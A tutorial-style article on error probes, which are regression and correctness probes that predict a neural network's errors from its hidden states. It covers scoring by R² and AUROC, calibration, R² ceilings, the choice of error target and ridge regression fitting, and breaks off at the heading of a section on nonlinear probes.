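# Predicting a neural network's errors from its hidden states: regression probes, their measurement problems and calibration

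## What an error probe is and what it can show

An error probe is a small statistical model that predicts how large a neural network's error will be on a particular input, using only the network's internal activity. Some researchers build error probes so that users can check or discard outputs that are probably far off. Others run much the same experiment to find out whether a trained network contains information about its own reliability, and in what sense that information belongs to the network.

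Take a network that receives the last seven days of temperature readings at a weather station and outputs a forecast of tomorrow's noon temperature. Between input and output it computes intermediate lists of numbers, layer by layer. The list at one layer, for one input, is the hidden state; say it has 32 entries. Training is over and the network's weights no longer change, which makes it the base network of the experiment. An experimenter runs it on 2,000 past days. For each day she stores the hidden state, looks up the temperature that actually occurred, and records the size of the miss. A forecast of 14 degrees on a day that reached 17 gives an error of 3, and so does a forecast of 20. To these 2,000 pairs she fits a linear formula:

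predicted error = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₃₂h₃₂ + b

Here h₁ to h₃₂ are the entries of the hidden state, and the probe consists of the 32 coefficients w and the constant b. The procedure also applies to language models, which process and continue text in small pieces called tokens. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) describes storing the activations of a chosen layer while the model processes a prompt, labelling each prompt, and training the probe on the pairs of activations and labels. A language model has a hidden state for every token at every layer, so the experimenter has to choose both a token and a layer.

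Linear probes are popular because they are so limited. A linear probe only weights and adds its inputs, so it succeeds only if the hidden state already contains the information in a fairly simple form. A large probe might instead carry out a computation that the base network never did. But even a linear probe with 33 adjustable numbers can fit coincidences in the data. Given only 33 days of data, it could normally match every recorded error exactly and still be useless for predicting the next day's error. The experimenter therefore fits the probe on part of the data, say 1,500 days (the training data), and scores it on the remaining 500 (the held-out data).

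The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the errors that the probe accounts for:

R² = 1 − (summed squared misses of the probe) / (summed squared misses of a constant guess at the mean error)

Suppose the errors on four held-out days are 1, 2, 3 and 6 degrees, with a mean of 3. Always guessing 3 misses by 2, 1, 0 and 3, and the squares of those misses add up to 14. A probe that predicts 2, 2, 3 and 4 misses by 1, 0, 0 and 2, and the squares add up to 5, so its R² is 1 − 5/14, or 0.64. A perfect probe scores 1, the constant guess scores 0, and a probe that does worse than the constant guess gets a negative score. This calculation only works if the errors differ from day to day, which experimenters can check with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean.

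Probes can reach high scores. *Estimating the Conditional Forecast-Revision Scale in Sequential Models* (2026) examines a quantity related to the error, roughly how far a network's forecast tends to move when new data arrive. The networks were recurrent, meaning that they read a sequence step by step and carry a state forward. The probe read 32 "gate" values, which regulate how much of the old state survives each step. Fitted on one half of the test sequences (about 27,000 points) and scored on the other half, it reached an R² of up to 0.89. The plain average of the 32 gates predicted almost nothing. The information lay in a particular weighted combination, which a linear probe can detect but a person glancing at the activations cannot.

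*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses linear probes to predict the size of an actual error, and they explain between 70 and 95 percent of its variance. The error is that of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that reconstructs a language model's activations from a small number of active features. The activations that the probe reads completely determine this error. The weather forecaster's error, by contrast, is partly due to chance. Identical readings over two weeks can be followed by different temperatures on the eighth day, and no probe on the hidden state could distinguish the two cases. This randomness lowers the R² ceiling, the highest score any predictor could achieve.

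### Right and wrong answers

In many tasks, such as answering trivia questions, an answer is either right or wrong. A probe for such a task is called a correctness probe, and it should give right answers higher scores than wrong ones. The common measure of its success is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random right answer scores above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three wrong answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, then the right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it.

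Stated probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 80 percent of the answers with a stated probability of 80 percent are right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, measures miscalibration by sorting predictions into ten equally full bins and averaging the gaps between stated probability and observed frequency. This average is called the expected calibration error. If a bin has a mean stated probability of 0.8 and 60 percent of its answers are right, its gap is 0.2.

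A predictor can rank problems well and still be poorly calibrated, as in one example from the same study. A predictor trained on trivia questions and then applied to arithmetic separated the problems that the model usually solved from the rest with an AUROC of 0.928. But its Brier score, the mean squared gap between probability and outcome, was 0.194, and a constant guess of 50 percent scores 0.25. When the training included arithmetic, the AUROC rose to 0.987 and the Brier score fell to 0.042. Because the ranking was already nearly right without arithmetic training, most of the improvement in the Brier score must have come from a change in the level of the predicted probabilities.

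### Decoding, use and report

If the weather probe does well on held-out days, the experimenter may conclude that the size of the error is decodable, meaning that an outside observer can compute a fair estimate of it from the hidden state. The held-out score is not evidence that the network uses this information, for instance by pulling its forecast towards the seasonal average on difficult days. It is also not evidence that the network can report the information, as a language model would if it stated low confidence when asked.

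A model may not use the information that a probe can decode from its hidden states. Zhou and Srikumar (2023) observe in *METAPROBE* that probing shows what a classifier can recover from a representation, but not how the representation leads to a decision. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a probe trained on the hidden state at the end of a language model's written reasoning to predict whether the final answer is wrong. Its subtitle calls the resulting signal "Diagnostic, Not Causal". A representation can also affect behaviour when the probe under test fails to decode it, as *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes.

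A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent because the probe may be the wrong one. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) compares two small networks that read the same hidden states of the language model Llama-2 and predict the number it will output. The network that treats the number's magnitude separately had a mean squared error 33 to 42 percent lower than the ordinary one. An experimenter who had tried only the ordinary design would have underestimated how much information the hidden states contain.

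A probe can decode more information from a model's hidden states than the model puts into words. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) found that a linear correctness probe predicted success better than the confidence that language models stated when asked. Some of the models sometimes answered "I don't know" without being told to, and these answers still correlated closely with the probe's score. That correlation does not establish that the direction the probe reads in the hidden states produced the answers.

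*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) also considers whether a model might represent its weaknesses without stating them. It fitted a probe to a model's hidden state just before the model stated its expected accuracy on a kind of task, then fitted the same probe to the hidden states of two other models. In the only case where a probe found anything particular to the model under study, the partial correlation (the correlation left after removing other influences) was 0.44 with that model's own hidden states, and 0.35 and 0.33 with those of the other two. The confidence interval for the 0.09 advantage included zero. A network's weaknesses can therefore be decodable from its own hidden states and about equally decodable from another network's, in which case "self-knowledge" seems a poor name for what the probe has found.

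### Before and after the true value

What an error probe can show depends on when the experimenter reads the hidden state. Suppose the weather network outputs its forecast for Tuesday on Monday evening. A probe that predicts Tuesday's error from Monday's hidden state anticipates the error, since the true temperature does not yet exist. If the network is recurrent and receives Tuesday's actual temperature as its next input, its new hidden state depends on that temperature and may still contain the old forecast. A probe that decodes the error from this state detects an error that has already occurred. An R² of 0.9 would be remarkable on Monday evening, but on Tuesday evening the probe may achieve it just by computing the difference between the forecast and the actual temperature.

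The clearest case of anticipation in language models is a probe on the last token of the question, before the model has produced any of its answer, as in the work of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a probe 48 tokens into the model's reasoning. Among cases where the model had not yet stated an answer, the probe predicted eventual correctness with an AUROC of 0.758. On a second set of questions, chosen to test for difficulty, plain features of the question predicted correctness about as well as the probe did.

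Probes on the answer fall in between. According to *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), information about truthfulness is concentrated in the exact answer tokens, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. At those tokens the model has chosen its answer, but nothing in its input has confirmed or refuted it. Because the probe can use the answer as well as the question, its score is not comparable with that of a probe on the question alone.

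### Where the method comes from

One forerunner of the error probe comes from the psychology of consciousness. Persaud and colleagues asked people to bet on their own decisions, reasoning that someone who performs above chance but bets badly is unaware of their own knowledge. *Know thyself* (Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans, 2010) simulated three of these experiments with pairs of networks. In each pair, a first-order network did the task and a second-order network placed a high or low wager on the result.

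In two of the simulations, the first network had to reproduce its input, and the second received the difference between that input and the first network's output, not its hidden states. This difference is the first network's error, so the second network registered an error that had already occurred. One of these simulations modelled a patient with blindsight, who can locate objects that he does not report seeing, and the other modelled people learning an artificial grammar. Only the third simulation, of a card game with four decks, resembles an error probe. The second network received the hidden unit activations of the network that chose the deck, and bet on whether the card would win or lose before the outcome was available. The two networks learned at the same time, so the first was not frozen. When the second network learned slowly, good betting developed later than good choices, as it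 does in people. When it learned fast, the two developed at nearly the same time.

The blindsight figures show how a crude score can mislead. With faint stimuli, the first network was right on 78.5 percent of trials. The second network bet well (high on a right answer, low on a wrong one) on only 48.5 percent, which Pasquali and colleagues describe as chance level. But their table shows that the first network was right on about 94 percent of trials with a high bet and about 72 percent of those with a low bet. The bets therefore did distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but the second network bet low too often, which is a failure of calibration rather than ranking.

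Pasquali and colleagues also distinguished knowledge "in the system" from knowledge "for the system". They classed the card-playing networks' knowledge as only "in the system", because the second network's representations depended on the same learning and the same task as the first network's, and so did not represent accuracy itself. This makes it harder to interpret a probe as evidence of self-knowledge. The card-playing simulation is the closest to a modern error probe, and Pasquali and colleagues credited it with the least self-knowledge, even though its second network was part of the system. A probe's output goes to the experimenter, and the base network never receives it.

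Machine-learning researchers arrived at similar designs with practical aims. *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes* (2018) attaches linear probes to the layers of a base model and feeds their outputs to another model that scores the base model's confidence. In *Predicting the Accuracy of Neural Networks from Final and Intermediate Layer Outputs*, DeChant, Han and Lipson (2019) trained a "meta" network to predict whether a "base" network's output would be right, using either that output or one intermediate layer. The meta network was correct 65 to 85 percent of the time across a range of tasks. This figure should be compared with the base network's own accuracy, because if a network is right on 80 percent of inputs, a predictor that always answers "right" is also correct 80 percent of the time. How much the inner layers add to the output is a separate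 question. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to a baseline built from output signals raised the AUROC by between 0.0016 and 0.0596.

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether large language models can predict the correctness of their answers, both after and before giving them. For P(True), the model sees one of its own answers and gives the probability that it is correct. For P(IK), short for "I know", the model estimates the probability that it will answer correctly before it gives any answer. To train P(IK), the researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the fraction of correct ones as the target. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. Without further training, its AUROC on other kinds of task ranged from 0.606 for filling in the missing word of a story to 0.928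 for arithmetic. P(IK) is not strictly a probe, because the researchers added a new output to the model and retrained the whole model with it, which may have created information that the original hidden states lacked.

P(IK) depends on more than the wording of the question. When the 52-billion-parameter model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, its P(IK) was 18 percent. This rose to 78 percent when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. Kadavath and colleagues still worried that the score might measure how hard a question is for anybody, so they compared two models of equal size, trained on different data, on the questions that only one of them got right. On the questions only model A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On those only B got right, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. The score is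 therefore partly specific to the model, but the difference is only five to seven percentage points.

### An unsettled vocabulary

Some people call an error probe a meta-probe and the practice meta-probing, but neither term is settled, and nor is "meta-model". In *MetaErr* (2026), the meta-model can learn to predict a regression network's absolute error, as an error probe does, but it uses the input image, not the hidden states. In *Meta-Models* (2024), Costarelli, Allen and colleagues use the word for a model that takes in another model's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language.

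METAPROBE, Zhou and Srikumar's method, has the name most likely to cause confusion. They trained about a thousand classifiers on the same language representation, then used geometric features, such as an example's distance to clusters of labelled examples, to predict what share of the classifiers would choose each label. METAPROBE predicts the classifiers' outputs, whether or not they are correct, and needs no true labels for the examples it makes predictions on, whereas training an error probe requires true labels.

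## Choosing the error to predict and checking that it varies

Even with true labels, the experimenter still has to choose which measure of error the probe should predict. The 3-degree misses in the weather example were absolute errors, which ignore direction. The signed error, the actual value minus the forecast, is +3 if the day is warmer than forecast and −3 if it is colder, and the squared error is 9 either way. For a network that outputs probabilities, the usual choice is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to what happened. If it gave rain an 80 percent chance, its log loss is 0.22 on a wet day and 1.61 on a dry one. A language model can be sampled many times on the same question, so the experimenter can also record its success rate, the share of right answers. Marking a single answer right or wrong gives a yes-or-no target, which calls for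 a correctness probe.

Statisticians were fitting one regression to the errors of another long before anyone probed a neural network. *Variance function estimation in regression model via aggregation procedures* (2021) describes a standard two-step method that fits a regression, then regresses its squared errors on the same inputs. The second regression estimates how the variance of the outcomes depends on the input. An error probe does the same with hidden states in place of the inputs.

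### Why the sign is hard to predict

The last layer of a forecasting network is often a linear formula with the same form as a linear probe:

forecast = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v₃₂h₃₂ + c

Suppose training has found the coefficients v and the constant c (the intercept) that make the sum of squared errors on the training days as small as possible. At that minimum, the derivative of the sum with respect to each coefficient is zero. If eᵢ is the signed error on day i, and hᵢⱼ is entry j of that day's hidden state, then

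derivative with respect to c: −2 Σᵢ eᵢ = 0

derivative with respect to vⱼ: −2 Σᵢ eᵢhᵢⱼ = 0

These are the normal equations of least squares. The first means that the signed errors average zero, and the two together mean that the signed error has zero covariance with every entry of the hidden state. A linear probe's output is a weighted sum of those entries, plus a constant, so it is also uncorrelated with the signed error. On the training days, the best linear probe of the last hidden layer therefore always predicts a signed error of zero, and its R² is exactly 0, however bad the forecasts are.

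The size of the error can be predictable even when the signed error is not. Suppose one entry h of the hidden state is 0 in calm weather and 1 in unsettled weather. Over four days, the signed errors are +1 and −1 on the two calm days and +4 and −4 on the two unsettled days. They average zero in both kinds of weather, so h does not help to predict them. But the formula 1 + 3h gives all four absolute errors exactly.

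Many training procedures add a penalty on large weights, λ times the sum of the squared v's. The second equation then becomes Σᵢ eᵢhᵢⱼ = λvⱼ, and the errors correlate positively with the forecasts. The penalty makes the forecasts too moderate, so days forecast to be warm tend to be even warmer than forecast. A probe would detect this correlation, but it is a side effect of the penalty. Stopping the training early can also leave the equations unsatisfied. The equations do not cover earlier layers or nonlinear probes, and they hold exactly only on the data used to fit the readout. A similar result holds for a classifier trained on log loss, if the signed error is the outcome (0 or 1) minus the predicted probability.

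*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proves more generally that, for any estimate f of a quantity Y and any predictor X, the average of (Y − f)·X is zero exactly when adding a multiple of X to f cannot lower the mean squared error. The best coefficient for X is that average divided by the average of X², so f can be improved whenever the first average is nonzero. If a probe predicts signed errors on new data, adding its output to the original forecast therefore gives a better forecast.

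The paper comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which calls the idea behind it the principle of unpredictable errors. A good estimator should not be able to predict the direction of its own errors, because it could already have corrected for any it could predict. ARC applies this to a hypothetical algorithm that estimates mathematical quantities from partial calculations. One of its examples is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. Before any calculation, the best guess is 4.5 for each digit, or 90 in total. The sixth digit of √101 is 5, and learning this raises the estimate to 90.5, but nobody could have predicted the direction of that change beforehand.

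The size of the error can still be predictable under this principle. If all twenty digits are unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, the estimate's error has a standard deviation of about 13. Once nineteen digits are known, the error cannot exceed 4.5. An estimator could predict this difference in error size even though it could not correct either estimate.

ARC has not found a satisfactory formal statement of the principle. It tried requiring that the errors be uncorrelated with a chosen set of predictors over a whole distribution of problems. It rejected this requirement, partly because the regression coefficients can be intractable to compute even for two simple predictors, and partly because the requirement excludes an estimator that looks reasonable. An experimenter with 1,500 days of data and 33 coefficients can compute them easily. For her, the principle is mainly a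 reason to expect little from a signed-error probe and to suspect a flaw in the forecasts if one succeeds.

That expectation applies only before the true value arrives. *Prediction emerges in RNNs trained for perception* (2026) fitted linear regressions from the hidden states of recurrent networks to the signed error of their latest prediction, after the networks had received the true value. The sequences came from musical compositions. Because the hidden state may contain both current and earlier observations, the study counted the error as encoded only if the regression beat the strictest of three benchmarks. In the main example, a network of 64 units, the regression did so for every composition. Networks with fewer than 32 units showed no such encoding.

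### Log loss and its blind spots

*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a network answering every yes-or-no question with a probability of 1/2 has a squared loss of 1/4 whether the correct answer is yes or no. Its log loss is always 0.69. A constant predicts either loss perfectly, even if the network is badly calibrated, so an error probe cannot improve on it.

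When the network's probability is near 1/2, the squared loss depends only a little on the correct answer. If the network gives "yes" a probability of p, the loss is (1 − p)² when the answer is yes and p² when it is no. At p = 0.55 these losses are 0.20 and 0.30, and at p = 0.95 they are 0.0025 and 0.90. A network whose probabilities are mostly near 1/2 therefore gives the probe little variation to predict, whether or not those probabilities are good. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several losses that are insensitive to the answer at different probabilities.

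A language model's log loss on the next token usually varies a lot, but perhaps for uninteresting reasons. Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, note that loss can be low because the text is trivially predictable, or high because it contains unpredictable detail that the model can safely ignore. A probe could therefore predict log loss well just by distinguishing legal boilerplate from telephone numbers. Scoring only the tokens that carry the answer is a better way to study the model's mistakes.

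### The R² ceiling

For errors of 1, 2, 3 and 6 degrees, the standard deviation is 1.87 and the mean 3, so the coefficient of variation (CV) is 0.62. A high CV does not guarantee that a probe can succeed, because the variation has two sources. Some days are harder to forecast than others, and on equally hard days the network is sometimes lucky. Write s for the size of the error on a given day, and m(x) for the average size over all the outcomes that could have followed the input x. No prediction from the input has a lower mean squared miss than m(x) itself. The variance of s splits into two parts:

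variance of s = variance of m(x) + average variance of s around m(x)

A predictor that knew m(x) exactly would still miss by the second part. Its R² would be the variance of m(x) divided by the variance of s. Since s and m(x) have the same mean, dividing both variances by the square of that mean turns them into squared CVs:

R² ceiling = (CV of m(x) / CV of s)²

A hidden state computed from the input alone cannot contain more information about the outcome than the input does, so the ceiling applies to every layer. It no longer applies once the network has received the outcome, and a probe can score above it by chance on a small held-out set. Where the input fully determines the error, as with the sparse autoencoders of the previous section, s equals m(x) and the ceiling is 1.

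Suppose each signed error is drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation (the spread) that depends on the input. The average absolute value of such a draw is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the spread, so the expected absolute error has the same CV as the spread. Call this CV c. Since the average squared error equals the average squared spread, the squared CV of the absolute errors themselves is (π/2)(1 + c²) − 1.

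| CV of the spread | CV of the absolute errors | R² ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.47 |

In the first row, all days are equally hard, so the wide variation in errors is all luck. The second row would fit a station where the spread is 1 degree on half of the days and 3 degrees on the other half. Even a probe that distinguished the two kinds of day perfectly would have an R² of only 0.26. However much the spread varies, the ceiling for absolute errors stays below 2/π, or 0.64.

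The highest R² a probe can reach also depends on the target. At the same station, the same flawless probe would have an R² of 0.16 for the squared error and 0.20 for the logarithm of the absolute error. Two studies that found the same thing may therefore appear to disagree because they report R² for different targets.

Economists met this problem with exchange rates. Andersen and Bollerslev (1998), in *Answering the Skeptics*, responded to the complaint that models of volatility, the changing spread of daily returns, explain almost none of the variation in squared returns. They fitted a standard model to five years of daily data and tested it on the following year. Its R² was 0.047 for the German mark against the dollar and 0.026 for the yen. If the fitted models were exactly right, the expected R² would still be only 0.064 for the mark and 0.096 for the yen. By that standard, the mark model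 achieved about three quarters of the attainable R² and the yen model about a quarter. With Gaussian errors, no model of this type can have an expected R² above 1/3.

Andersen and Bollerslev also showed that a less noisy target raises the R² a forecast can reach. A day's squared return is a very noisy measure of that day's volatility, and the sum of its squared hourly returns is a much better one. In simulations of the two fitted models, using the hourly sum as the target raised the R² of the daily forecasts to 0.383 and 0.419. When compared with the true volatility, which is known in a simulation, the forecasts explained about half of the variance.

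### Repeating the measurement

A language model can answer the same question many times, so we can estimate its success rate on each question and use that as the target. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question, which gives a much less noisy target than a single answer. Suppose the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. If the target is a single answer, scored 1 or 0, the R² ceiling is 1/3. If the target is the share of right answers among 30 samples, the ceiling is 0.94.

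The experimenter can also use repeats to estimate the ceiling directly. If they draw two independent answers to each question, the correlation between the two scores across questions equals the R² ceiling for a single answer. The luck in one answer is unrelated to the luck in the other, so only differences between questions produce a correlation.

A probe for the success rate predicts how often the model gets a question right, but it cannot identify which of two answers to the same question is wrong. To do that, the experimenter needs to predict whether a single answer is correct, using a hidden state from after the model has produced it. A ceiling calculated from the question alone then no longer applies. She may also want to keep the repeated answers as a rival predictor. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* includes statistics of repeated generations in the baseline that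 hidden states have to improve on.

### When the errors barely vary

Some networks output many numbers at once, such as tomorrow's temperatures at 100 stations. The experimenter may then measure the overall error by its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared errors. If the k errors are independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each squared error has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. Their sum has a mean of k and a standard deviation of √(2k), so its coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, is √(2/k). Taking the square root roughly halves the CV to about 1/√(2k), which is 0.07 for k = 100.

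With such a small CV, always guessing the mean norm misses by less than 6 percent on average. A probe that predicts the network's total error to within 6 percent might therefore have learned nothing. A probe's relative error is informative only when compared with that of the constant guess. R² includes this comparison, and a probe on such data can easily have a negative R².

Having many outputs can also help the experimenter, because luck averages out across them much as it does across repeated answers. Suppose the norm over 100 stations has a CV of 0.3. Independent luck alone would give a CV of about 0.07, and because CVs combine by their squares, it contributes about 6 percent of the variance. If the rest comes from days that are hard to forecast at every station, the R² ceiling is about 0.94. However, errors at neighbouring stations tend to be correlated, so 100 stations may average out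 luck no better than ten independent ones would.

### When a few errors dominate

If the CV is well above 1, a few huge errors may determine the score. For example, 100 held-out days might have absolute errors of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 degrees on 33 days each, and one error of 30 degrees because the thermometer broke. The CV is then 2.3. Probe A predicts all 99 ordinary errors exactly but predicts the mean error, 1.29 degrees, for the day the thermometer broke, and its R² is 0.03. Probe B predicts 30 degrees for that day and 1 degree for every other day. Its R² is 0.98, even though it can't distinguish the ordinary days from one another.

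Taking the logarithm of all the errors and predictions reverses the probes' order, giving A an R² of 0.70 and B 0.34. An experimenter can also replace each error by its rank, so that the largest counts as 100th out of 100 whether it is 30 degrees or 3. B would be the better probe for catching broken thermometers, but testing whether the hidden states distinguish easy days from hard ones requires the logarithms or the ranks.

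*Variance Function Estimation* (Davidian and Carroll, 1986) compares how efficiently each target can be used to estimate how the spread depends on the input. For Gaussian errors, squared errors are the most efficient. Absolute errors are 12 percent less efficient, so they need about 14 percent more data for the same precision. Logarithms are 59 percent less efficient and need about 2.4 times as much data as squared errors. But squared errors lose their advantage over absolute errors if just two observations in a thousand come from a wider distribution. If the errors follow a double exponential distribution, which has fatter tails than a Gaussian, absolute errors are 25 percent more efficient than squared errors. These figures assume symmetric errors, large samples and regressions that give less weight to inputs with a large spread. They measure the precision of the fitted formula, not how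 high its R² will be.

Logarithms have the opposite weakness, as they exaggerate tiny errors. On a natural logarithmic scale, an error of 10 degrees is 2.3 units above an error of 1 degree, while an error of 0.001 degrees is 6.9 units below it. A forecast that is nearly right by luck can therefore distort the fit more than a terrible one. Davidian and Carroll recommend discarding a few of the smallest errors before taking logarithms. If the thermometer rounds to whole degrees, some errors will be exactly zero, which has no logarithm, so the experimenter can instead add a small constant to every error.

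For an ordinary forecasting network, absolute error seems the best default. It is in the same units as the forecast, is robust to moderate outliers and does not become extremely large when the true value is near zero.

### Before fitting a probe

The experimenter should first check that the errors come from days on which the base network did not train. For a linear model, the expected squared error on a training point is too small by a fraction called the leverage. The average leverage is the number of coefficients divided by the number of data points. A linear model with 33 coefficients fitted to 330 days therefore understates its squared errors by 10 percent on average, and by more on days with unusual readings, which may well be the days it forecasts worst. A deep network can fit its training data almost perfectly, in which case its training errors are of very little use for predicting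 its later errors.

A researcher should look at the signed errors even if she means to predict their size. If a network's temperature forecasts are 5 degrees too low on average, nearly all of the signed errors will be positive, and the absolute error will be nearly the same as the signed error. A probe could then score well by finding a correction that the readout should have included. Subtracting the average error or refitting the readout on new data makes the simplest of these corrections beforehand.

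She should then plot the error sizes and calculate their mean and CV, separately for the training days and the test days. She should also trace the largest errors to their causes and calculate how much of the total squared deviation comes from the top 1 percent. If one faulty sensor accounts for most of that total, she should fix the data or change the target. She can also calculate how far off the constant guess is, since she will need that figure to support any later claim about the probe's accuracy.

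She can then compare the CV with the value that luck alone would produce, which is 0.76 for the absolute value of a single Gaussian error and about 1/√(2k) for a norm over k outputs. A higher value is only weak evidence that the spread varies, because luck may not be Gaussian. For example, double exponential errors with the same spread every day have absolute values with a CV of 1. Their R² ceiling is 0, but she would calculate a ceiling of 0.27 if she assumed they were Gaussian with a varying spread. If repeats are possible, the correlation between them can show whether the spread varies. Otherwise, she can calculate the ceiling under several plausible distributions and report the range.

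A researcher should settle on a target before she sees any probe's score, since trying five targets and reporting the best one makes a high score by chance more likely. If the estimated ceiling on the score is only 0.05, even a perfect probe would look like a failure, and she needs a less noisy target before she can learn much about the hidden states from a score.

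## Fitting a regression probe to hidden states

After choosing a target, the experimenter switches off any randomness used only in training, such as dropout, which sets a random share of the units to zero. She then runs the frozen base network on days it did not train on and collects its hidden states and errors.

She divides the 2,000 days of the weather example into, say, 1,200 training days for fitting the coefficients, 300 validation days for comparing settings, and 500 test days for the final score. Consecutive days have similar weather and similar hidden states, so a random split would put many test days next to a training day, and the probe could score well just by using features that identify the week. Assigning whole months to a single part is safer because it keeps more of the related examples together. For a similar reason, *Prediction emerges in RNNs trained for perception* kept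 all the movements of a Bach composition on the same side of its split.

### Layers, tokens and scales

An experimenter can choose a layer and a token in a language model by trying many combinations. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) predicted whether language models would solve mathematics and programming problems. They fitted a separate probe for every layer at each of the last few tokens of the prompt. These tokens belong to the chat template, the fixed text that separates the user's message from the model's reply. Their hidden states still differ between problems because the model carries information forward from the problem.

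The best layer varied with the problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, it was layer 20 on school problems from the GSM8K dataset and layer 28 on problems from the AIME, an American competition. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* avoided choosing a single layer by joining the hidden states of the last eight layers into one list of 32,768 numbers. This worked better than using single layers, but with a longer list a probe can also fit more coincidences in its training data.

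Before fitting, the experimenter standardises each entry of the hidden state by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. She does this because the method below penalises large coefficients, and the size of a coefficient depends on the scale of its entry. If one entry's values are a hundred times larger than another's, its coefficient is a hundredth as large for the same effect, and its penalty is a ten-thousandth as large. She calculates the means and standard deviations from the training days alone and uses the same values for the other days.

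### Ridge regression

Let zᵢ be the standardised hidden state on training day i, and sᵢ the size of that day's error. Ridge regression chooses the coefficients w and the constant b that minimise

Σᵢ (sᵢ − b − w·zᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

The first sum is the ordinary squared miss. The second is the penalty on large weights that the previous section described for a network's readout, here applied to the probe. The constant b carries no penalty. The solution is

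b = s̄

w = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ Zᵀ(s − s̄)

where Z has one row per training day and one column per entry, s is the list of errors, s̄ is their mean, and I is the identity matrix. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary least squares. If the hidden state has more entries than there are training days, the matrix ZᵀZ has no inverse and least squares has no unique solution, but any positive λ gives it one.

With a single entry and n training days, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares coefficient by n/(n + λ). For 1,200 days and a λ of 300, the factor is 0.8. With many correlated entries, the factor is nv/(nv + λ) along each principal direction (the uncorrelated directions into which the hidden states' variation divides), where v is the variance in that direction. With the same n and λ, a direction with a variance of 2 keeps 89 percent of its coefficient and one with a variance of 0.01 keeps 4 percent.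 Shrinking the low-variance directions more usually protects the probe from noise, but it can also hide a real error signal that lies in one of them. The shrinkage also makes w depend on λ as well as on the network, which matters to anyone who wants to intervene on the hidden state along w.

An error probe scored by R² needs the constant b. Without it, the predictions from standardised entries would average about zero on the training days, even if the network's errors averaged 3 degrees. Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted their linear probes without a constant, but they scored the probes by how well they ranked problems, and adding a constant to every prediction does not change a ranking.

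### Choosing the penalty and scoring the probe

The experimenter fits one probe for each of several values of λ and keeps the one with the lowest squared miss on the validation days. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried eight values from 0.001 to 10,000, each ten times the one before. As λ grows, the coefficients shrink towards zero and the probe approaches the constant guess. If the largest value does best, the experimenter should extend the range. If the largest value is still best after repeated extensions, the probe has learned little that carries over to new days.

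Leave-one-out cross-validation needs no separate validation set, because it predicts each training example from a probe fitted to all the others. Ridge regression requires only one fit per penalty to do this, since the error on a left-out example equals its error under the probe fitted to all the examples, divided by one minus the example's leverage. *Prediction emerges in RNNs trained for perception* chose its penalties this way. The method suits independent examples better than time series, where the moments just before and after a left-out one are nearly identical to it, so a penalty that is too small can look good. Leaving out a whole composition or month at a time would be safer.

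After choosing the layer, token and penalty, the experimenter runs the winning probe once on the test days. She cannot report its validation score, because the best probe in a large search scores well partly by luck. Searching 28 layers, five candidate tokens and eight penalties already means choosing among 1,120 probes. The best probe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an AUROC of 0.891 on validation problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and 0.846 on the test problems. On the AIME, with only 30 test problems, its AUROC fell from 0.867 in validation to 0.679 in testing.

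Some of these drops seem too large to come from luck in the search alone. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with adjustable reasoning effort, the best probe at medium effort fell from 0.921 to 0.629 on GSM8K, although both sets contained more than a thousand problems. An experimenter who sees a drop this large should check whether the two sets differ in some way.

A baseline is a regression that predicts the same errors from something simpler than the hidden state, such as the length of the question or yesterday's temperature. It should have the same training days, range of penalties and single test as the probe. Otherwise the probe may predict better only because the experimenter put more effort into it.

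### Linear and nonlinear probes

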